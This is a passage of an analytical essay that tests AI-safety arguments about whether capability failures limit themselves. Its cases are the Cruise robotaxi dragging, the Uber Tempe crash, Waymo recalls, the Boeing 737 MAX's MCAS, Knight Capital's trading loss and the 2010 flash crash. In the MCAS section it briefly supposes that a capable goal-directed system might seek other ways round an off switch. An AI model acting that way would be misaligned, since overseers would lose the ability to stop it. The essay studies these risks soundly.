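A "belief" here is the estimate of the world that software uses to choose an action, and the word does not imply a mind. The robotaxi had false beliefs about where the woman was and whether it had reached an acceptable place to stop. It then carried out the manoeuvre those beliefs called for, steering and accelerating without difficulty.

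Someone who saw only the video might infer that the car had the wrong goal, because it behaved as if clearing the lane mattered more than the person underneath it. The behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2022 does not easily exclude this reading. The car's behaviour was consistent with that goal, and Cruise told regulators that a software update would have kept the car still, so a modest change might have been enough to make it "capable" of the intended response.

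The faulty-gauge example suggests a better test: whether correcting the car's information would have changed its behaviour. If the robotaxi's software had registered a frontal impact, its existing rules would have kept the car stationary, so the fault lay mainly in its information. A car designed to clear the lane regardless of harm might have applied more power after correctly detecting the trapped woman.

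This distinction did not help the woman, because the software never corrected its error. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so it could not use this evidence that it was wrong.

One part of the design does look more like a badly chosen objective. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, but its rules still allowed the car to move by itself after a side impact with such an object. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds and found the manoeuvre already under way. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have influenced the design. If so, Cruise gave too much weight to clearing the road. Better sensors alone would not have fixed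 that mistake, although a correct impact location would still have prevented the dragging.

The crash complicates both sides of the argument about incompetence. A capability failure caused severe injury, as critics such as Bundy would expect, but a car that could not pull over by itself would have done less damage.

### The test car that could not settle on a label

Five years earlier, in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman* (2019) quotes the board's chairman as saying that the system then "waffled" between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle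 and something else.

Each label changed the system's forecast of where she would go. As IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown that she was heading into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it could apply that label only near a crosswalk. The NTSB's report, quoted in Streetsblog SF (2019), attributed this to a design that "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

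This was also a false belief, but the Uber car had different authority to act from the Cruise robotaxi. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard. Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, according to the NTSB's preliminary report as described in Streetsblog SF's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The car had been travelling at 43 mph and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The human operator, who was there to take over in an emergency, braked only after the impact.

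Reducing a system's authority therefore does not always reduce the harm it can do. Uber did not let its fast-moving car brake hard by itself, and relied on a person who did not react in time. Cruise let its car start moving again after a collision without human approval. In both crashes, it would have been safer to let the car stop by itself but require human approval before it moved again.

### Why one person was hurt, and not more

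The San Francisco woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise paid her more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). Ordinary physical facts limited the harm. The robotaxi was a small hatchback on a street with a 25 mph speed limit, and it could injure only people in or near its path. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car moving at 39 mph, as in Tempe, has more than four times the energy of a car of the same mass moving at 18.6 mph.

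Partly by luck, the car stopped dragging the woman without human help, which seems to support the claim that capability failures stop on their own. The left rear wheel was spinning on her leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor, according to the passage of the report that The Autopian quotes. This additional error stopped the car after 20 feet. Without it, the car might have driven up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. That distance was a limit of sorts, and Cruise's engineers could have worked it out in advance. A system that repeats a wrong command after each interruption, as one on the Boeing 737 MAX did, has no such built-in limit.

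The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that 950 vehicles ran the affected software. Any of them might have pulled over in the same way after hitting a person low on the ground. That kind of collision is rare, so without a fix the fleet would more likely have injured people one at a time, over months or years, than many on the same evening.

On the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify it. Cruise said that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. By a standard statistical rule, however, five million miles without a pedestrian injury rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one per 1.7 million miles. The company also could not use a good average to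 predict how its cars would respond to the next collision of this type.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, because Cruise's vehicles might not be able to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and because the company had not disclosed the pull-over manoeuvre at its first meeting with the department. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably obscured it and nobody went on to mention the dragging. It found no proof that they meant to mislead the regulators. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

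Cruise then paused driverless service in every city and, on 2 November, filed a recall of all 950 systems to fix their software. The regulators had the power to stop the fleet, but they needed to know what the car had done to use that power properly.

### Recalls and crash rates in 2025 and 2026

Heavy rain can affect a whole city at once, so identical robotaxis can make the same error within hours of each other. On 20 April 2026, an empty car from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). In Austin, cameras recorded several Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling.

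The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On higher-speed roads, the cars might detect standing water and slow down but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Regulators estimated that every car in the recall had the defect. Shared software also let Waymo respond quickly, with an interim update sent to every car by the day of the San Antonio accident.

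Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo had not yet made its cars better at recognising construction zones, so it limited the harm by keeping them off freeways while it worked on a fix.

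On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The earlier measures seem not to have covered every case, since closed freeway lanes were a problem again.

Over the same period, Waymo's cars have done better than human drivers in the published comparisons, though Waymo helped to produce the main ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks would predict. Over 56.7 million miles, they found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

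Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance.

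A comparison covering several companies is less favourable to autonomous vehicles and less reliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers across the United States. According to the paper, its incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. The incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

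If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent many ordinary crashes but still make some errors that an attentive person would not. This supports a modest version of the small-harm reading, in which capability failures in robotaxis do less damage on average than human error. The averages are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer than injuries, or about an event that affects hundreds of cars at once. They also cover only Waymo's system on the roads where Waymo chose to run it, so they don't show that another company's cars are safe.

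## An aircraft system that kept repeating its error: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Cruise robotaxi stopped after 20 feet because a second error interrupted the first. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control function repeatedly gave the same wrong command while the pilots tried to counter it, and two aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a field south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

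### How MCAS worked

A wing stalls, or loses lift, if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s when its nose was very high. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also turn the stabiliser, using switches on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

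Indonesia's transport safety committee, known as KNKT, described the original design in its report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Four features of that design mattered in the accidents:

- **One sensor.** The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS ran on one of two computers, which read only the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns from flight to flight, and MCAS never compared the two readings.
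- **Large commands.** The stabiliser's scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS command moved it from 4.6 to 2.1 in nine seconds, so two commands of that size would have used all the remaining nose-down travel. With the wing flaps retracted, MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches did.
- **Repetition.** Pilots could stop or reverse a command with their switches, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS gave a new command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim each time.
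- **No veto from the control column.** On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling it up.

MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could also stop it with either of two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that turns the stabiliser.

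### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left sensor. The replacement was misaligned, and its reading differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, the aircraft repeatedly trimmed itself nose-down until the crew used a cutout switch, as FlightGlobal reported from KNKT's findings. The crew flew on to Jakarta and logged the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the continuous stall warning or the checklist that had led them to the switch. This omission made it harder for the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew to respond properly, according to the list of causes reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

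The next crew took off at about 6:20 the following morning. The false reading triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it distorted his speed and altitude displays. When the flaps first retracted, the aircraft trimmed nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS for nearly three minutes. The crew then retracted them, apparently without knowing that extending them had stopped MCAS. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the decision.

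KNKT's log lists 21 MCAS commands over the next five and a quarter minutes, and the crew countered every one. By the log's rounded times, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 96 seconds and the crew trimmed nose-up for about 120. The first officer spent part of this time looking through the checklist for unreliable airspeed while answering air traffic control.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows the next four commands, counting back from when the flight data recorder stopped. The stabiliser was at 5.4 when the first command began.

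| Seconds before the end | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Stabiliser after the MCAS command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 |
| 39 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 |

In this last minute, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for only 10. He also pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS began another command one second before the recording ended. It could still move the stabiliser, so neither pilot had left a cutout switch in the off position.

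### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had more information. After the first crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

The Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) reconstructed the flight in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. Because of the faulty left reading, the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed and then disconnected. MCAS activated four seconds later.

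MCAS's first command lasted nine seconds and took the stabiliser to 2.1. The captain trimmed nose-up for about two seconds, which brought it only to 2.3. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS issued a second command. He trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which again brought the stabiliser to 2.3. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move because its motor had no power.

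The crew had used the off switch within about 40 seconds of the first command, but the switch could not undo the earlier commands. The stabiliser stayed at 2.3, and for the next two and a half minutes the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines remained at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The false reading had also made the flight computer stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, without an explicit alert.

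The crew then restored power to the motor and made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS gave its fourth command and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that command began, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame MCAS. Ethiopia's EAIB concluded that the probable cause was repeated MCAS commands triggered by the false reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American NTSB held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week. It also found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and objected that the EAIB's report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. The EAIB instead pointed to electrical and flight-control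 faults in the months before the crash.

Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, the failure would not necessarily have ended by itself. On the flight from Denpasar and during the third command on flight 302, MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser because a pilot cut the power.

### Persistence without a goal

These flights do not fit the self-stopping reading of the claim, which says that a failing system soon runs out of effective things to do. MCAS was using a badly wrong value for the aircraft's angle of attack, but it could still move the stabiliser quickly and accurately, and it kept doing so until each aircraft crashed.

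MCAS kept repeating its command because the sensor's error lasted and the five-second rule allowed the system to act on it again. According to KNKT, the pilots' own corrections were part of the loop, because using the trim switches reset MCAS. A timer and a faulty sensor reading, without any aim, produced behaviour that a person watching the tail might have mistaken for the aircraft resisting its crew.

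One could instead describe MCAS as competently pursuing a wrong target. It was built to lower the nose while the angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold, and it did this very well. It responded only to the reading, whether or not that matched the true angle. Under the behavioural definition of a goal that Shah and colleagues use, its actions were consistent with the goal of lowering the reading.

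The faulty-gauge test supports calling this a capability failure. With a correct reading, MCAS would not have activated in normal flight, and KNKT notes that it was designed to return the stabiliser to its earlier position once the measured angle had fallen far enough. Its designers had the right purpose in mind but gave it too little information to achieve it. The distinction Langosco and colleagues draw between an agent and a device also supports this view, because engineers know the rule MCAS followed, and treating it as an agent explains nothing more than the rule does.

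Whether the 346 deaths count for or against the claim that capability failures limit themselves depends on how MCAS is described. If it was pursuing a wrong goal, a defender of the claim can say that the crashes are not evidence about incompetence. But if a rule this simple has a goal, then so does almost any automatic control, including a thermostat with a broken thermometer. Pursuing a wrong goal would then no longer be a special danger of capable systems.

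The descriptions also lead to different expectations about the off switch. After the Ethiopian crew cut the power, MCAS sent one more command to a motor that no longer had power, and it had no other way to lower the nose. A capable system that really aimed to lower the nose might have looked for another way. MCAS persisted against correction only by repeating itself, and in that respect it fits the ceiling reading, on which a system's surroundings limit the harm. That limit was still very high for a single flight, since a crash could kill everyone on board and anyone underneath.

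### One fault in 4,800 aircraft

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected that, without a fix, the aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over a fleet life of about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The projection assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

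Dividing 15.4 accidents by 4,800 aircraft gives about one accident for every 312 aircraft over their working lives. An airline with ten of them would have about a 97% chance of never losing one to this fault, and could reasonably conclude from its own experience that the aircraft was safe. Across the whole fleet, the same risk means a fatal accident roughly every three years. If each killed as many people as the two crashes did on average, about 2,700 people would die.

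Every MAX had the same weakness, but the failures were not correlated, because a sensor had to go wrong on each aircraft separately to trigger it. The accidents would have been spread over decades, which gave regulators a chance to act after the first one. They would have had no such chance if a single event could have corrupted the readings on many aircraft in the same hour.

The second crash suggests that the FAA's estimate was too low. Even with all 4,800 aircraft in service, the projected rate implies only about a 12% chance of a fatal accident in the 132 days between the crashes, and the fleet was still much smaller than that. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, so it could have been bad luck. But according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, industry estimates based on unofficial data were about two catastrophic accidents per million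 flights for the MAX, compared with one per ten million for the previous 737.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

In late November 2018, Fortune (2018) reported from the flight data that the Lion Air pilots had countered MCAS many times and that each correction stopped it only temporarily. The FAA had issued an airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety order, on 7 November. It completed its risk analysis on 3 December but did not ground the MAX until after the second crash, as FlightGlobal reported. In the four months between the directive and that crash, the main protection against a wrong MCAS command was the crew's ability to recognise it and respond correctly, using the instructions they had received since the first crash.

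Like Cruise's executives, the FAA had the power to stop a fleet but did not use it at first. Neither the robotaxis nor MCAS could have prevented a grounding, so a defender of the self-limiting claim can fairly say that people could end the harm whenever they chose. However, 157 more people died before the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

The case also counts against the argument that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. The MAX had passed the FAA's certification process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. It noted that both organisations had suggested the certification followed the rules, and concluded that the rules were therefore inadequate. The 346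 deaths are far below the scale of harm that the DeepMind researchers had in mind, but the case shows that an established safety system can approve a dangerous design and leave it in service after a fatal crash.

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing and regulators made changes to the aircraft. Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It would activate only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. The first change makes MCAS less likely to activate by mistake, and the other two limit what it can do if that happens, even if both sensors give the same false reading.

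## Automated trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and the flash crash of 2010

Boeing's redesign prevented MCAS from acting more than once on the same false reading. An old trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, once had a similar limit, a counter that stopped it when it had bought or sold enough. Knight disabled the counter by accident in 2005. On 1 August 2012, a second mistake switched the program back on, and in about 45 minutes it made trades that cost the company more than $460 million.

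On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. This "flash crash" grew because many working programs reacted to one another, whereas Knight's loss came from one firm's broken program.

### Old code on one server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the Knight failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

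The failure occurred in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends those to the exchanges. Knight was updating the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

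A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server in 2012, Power Peg kept sending small orders for each of them, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

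The defective code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. The final loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second, though it also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

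Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Withdrawing an update is a natural response to trouble on its first day, but this left the old Power Peg code on all eight servers while flagged orders kept arriving. If Knight spread those orders evenly, about one in eight had been triggering Power Peg before the removal, and any of them could afterwards.

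This was a capability failure by the faulty-gauge test. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. If it had, Power Peg would have stopped under its own rule. The missing count was so expensive because the program was still very good at the rest of its job, placing orders quickly.

The failure did not stop by itself. It ended when Knight stopped the router from sending orders, and several controls that might have ended it sooner were missing or useless:

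- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- A cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 had done so.
- The account that collected the unexplained shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.
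- The main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Staff had to know them by heart, and the monitor fell behind when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Another hour of losses at the same average rate would have brought the total to more than $1 billion.

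Knight's capital also limited what the company could lose, but it did not limit the trading. No automatic control compared the firm's total exposure with its capital, so the router could have kept trading after Knight could no longer cover its losses. The other firms in those trades, or whoever guaranteed the trades, might then have had to bear the remaining losses. The SEC found that the episode caused "significant net capital problems", and Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

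In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Knight's own loss therefore does not measure the harm to other investors.

### Thirty minutes in May 2010

The main official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. It begins with traders already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of unfilled buy orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the early morning.

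Two minutes later, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, the first 75,000 of that sale, using manual trading and algorithms that did consider price and time.

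High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and seldom hold a contract for long, were probably among the first buyers. The table shows what happened next, according to the joint report.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The E-Mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
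| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-Mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and then starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The fund's algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused. It sold the other 40,000 or so while prices were recovering. The effect of a large automated sale therefore depended on what other traders were doing, and the sale was not enough by itself to make the market fall.

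### How a cascade grows

A cascade spreads through the reactions of other systems, whereas the copies in a correlated failure need not affect one another at all.

A simple model shows why cascades are hard to predict. Suppose that an initial sale of size $x$ makes other traders sell $gx$, that their selling causes further sales of $g^2x$, and so on. If $g$ is below 1, the total is

$$x + gx + g^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-g}.$$

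Total sales are twice the original amount if $g = 0.5$, ten times if $g = 0.9$, and a hundred times if $g = 0.99$. If $g$ reaches 1, the selling continues until something outside the chain interrupts it. In real markets, $g$ varies. Low prices usually attract buyers, which reduces $g$, but frightened buyers may withdraw, which increases it. An engineer who examined only the first program would learn $x$ but nothing about $g$.

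On 6 May, one such loop involved trading volume. The fund's algorithm sold more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more sales. But high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth, which raised volume without adding much real demand. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their net holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume would have required the fund to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

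Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. Falling share prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell if a price drops to a chosen level.

Individual firms' safety measures then contributed to a second crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms posted only because they had to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

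The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, so a sale at half the earlier price was not cancelled. Still, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

The fund's algorithm sold at the rate the fund had chosen, and correcting its price data would have changed nothing because its rule ignored price. The robotaxi and Knight's router, by contrast, acted on incorrect information that someone could simply have corrected. The fund's algorithm looks more like a program with a badly chosen objective, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where agents optimize a goal that leaves out something important. A defender of the self-limiting claim could fairly object to counting the flash crash as an accident of incompetence. But the algorithm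 did not need great skill or an attempt to escape control to do damage beyond its own trades, because other systems were connected to the same market.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report presented staff findings, and the two commissions took no position on them. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers as well as the large sale.

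In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually, using transaction records for more than 15,000 E-Mini accounts from the day of the crash and the three days before it. They used the earlier days to identify accounts that traded throughout the day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings changed as prices changed.

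The relationship was much the same during the fall as on the earlier days. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and never more than 6,000 together with slower intermediaries, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. If they are right, these programs made the fall worse by trading as they did on any other day.

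Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market draw on buyers in others. They argue that arbitrage broke down during the crash, so the fund had to rely on buyers in its own market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they found that prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their account is compatible with the joint report's if arbitrage first carried the selling into the stock market and then failed.

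In 2015, the American government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport, of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, says he allegedly made $40 million in profits this way. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reported. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish how much his spoofing affected prices on 6 May.

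If spoofing was a main cause of the crash, then a person deliberately exploited the algorithms' weaknesses, and the case is partly one of misuse, not only incompetence. If the joint report and Aldrich and colleagues are right, ordinary trading in a nervous market was enough to cause the crash.

### When people have to build the ceiling

Some of the limits on the Cruise robotaxi were physical, since a small car can injure only the people it reaches. Trading software has few such limits. Knight's router could trade as fast as its servers and the exchanges allowed, and it could have continued until somebody stopped it. An automatic limit tied to Knight's capital might have capped the damage, but Knight had not built one.

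This is a problem for the claim that the deployment context limits the harm from incompetence. If the limit is a safeguard, it exists because people built it, so the claim gives little reassurance where nobody has built one.

The ceiling reading still holds as a claim that safeguards are more reliable against incompetence than against a skilled system with a wrong goal. Power Peg could not have hidden its trades or moved money to another account, so even a simple limit would probably have worked. But this only helps a company that has installed safeguards.

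Someone could have estimated a ceiling on Knight's losses in advance from the router's speed, the firm's capital and the time staff would need to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned when it reviewed its controls. The review was supposed to meet a November 2010 rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate of compliance in March 2012, five months before the failure. The company later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule.

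No one could have made such an estimate from the fund's algorithm alone, because its effect on the market depended on how thousands of other accounts would react, which few people outside the exchange could have known. A description of the algorithm would have sounded reassuring, since it would sell no more than 75,000 contracts and aim for only 9% of the trading volume.

The exchange's five-second pause was a deliberate limit on the damage, and it worked at least in part. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it takes effect when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders can enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets a new price. The pause limits sudden jumps but not the total fall, and the E-Mini had already dropped by at least 55 points in four and a half minutes when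 the pause took effect.

The recovery began almost as soon as trading resumed. The gap between buying and selling prices in the E-Mini quickly returned to normal, according to CFTC staff findings reported by FIA, a futures industry association. CME, which runs the exchange, said the pause may have moderated the slide, Euromoney's *FX news* reported. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports it. The pause did not protect individual shares, some of which kept falling after the E-Mini began to rise.

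The exchange-wide pause stopped all E-Mini trading at once and gave buyers time to return, but the pauses inside individual firms removed buyers from a stock market that stayed open. A safeguard that limits one firm's losses can therefore increase losses for everyone else.

### Limits introduced after the crash

Within weeks, the SEC announced that it was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The first version covered S&P 500 stocks. The SEC also banned stub quotes, and in 2012 it approved "limit up–limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving band around each stock's recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses.

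Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares after a large fall, already existed in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The SEC approved lower thresholds in 2012. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. On 6 May 2010, the main indices were already down more than 4% when they lost another 5–6%, so the new 7% threshold would have stopped trading. The breakers halted the market on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

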